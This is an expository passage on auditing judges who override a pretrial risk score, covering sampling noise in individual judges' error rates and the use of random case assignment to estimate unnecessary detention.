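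If only the best judges could override the score, courts would struggle to identify them. A typical judge in the mid-Atlantic city handled about 610 cases and released about 50 people against the tool's advice. If the underlying rate of trouble among such people is 20 percent, one judge's observed rate could easily fall anywhere from 9 to 31 percent by chance alone. An audit can more reliably compare groups of judges, or the reasons they give.

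An audit that counts only visible failures would also make judges harsher, because the records never show that a judge jailed a harmless person. A court that assigns cases at random can estimate these mistakes by comparing strict and lenient judges. Parole boards that sit in panels could also assign cases at random, so that auditors can estimate how many harmless people the boards keep in prison.
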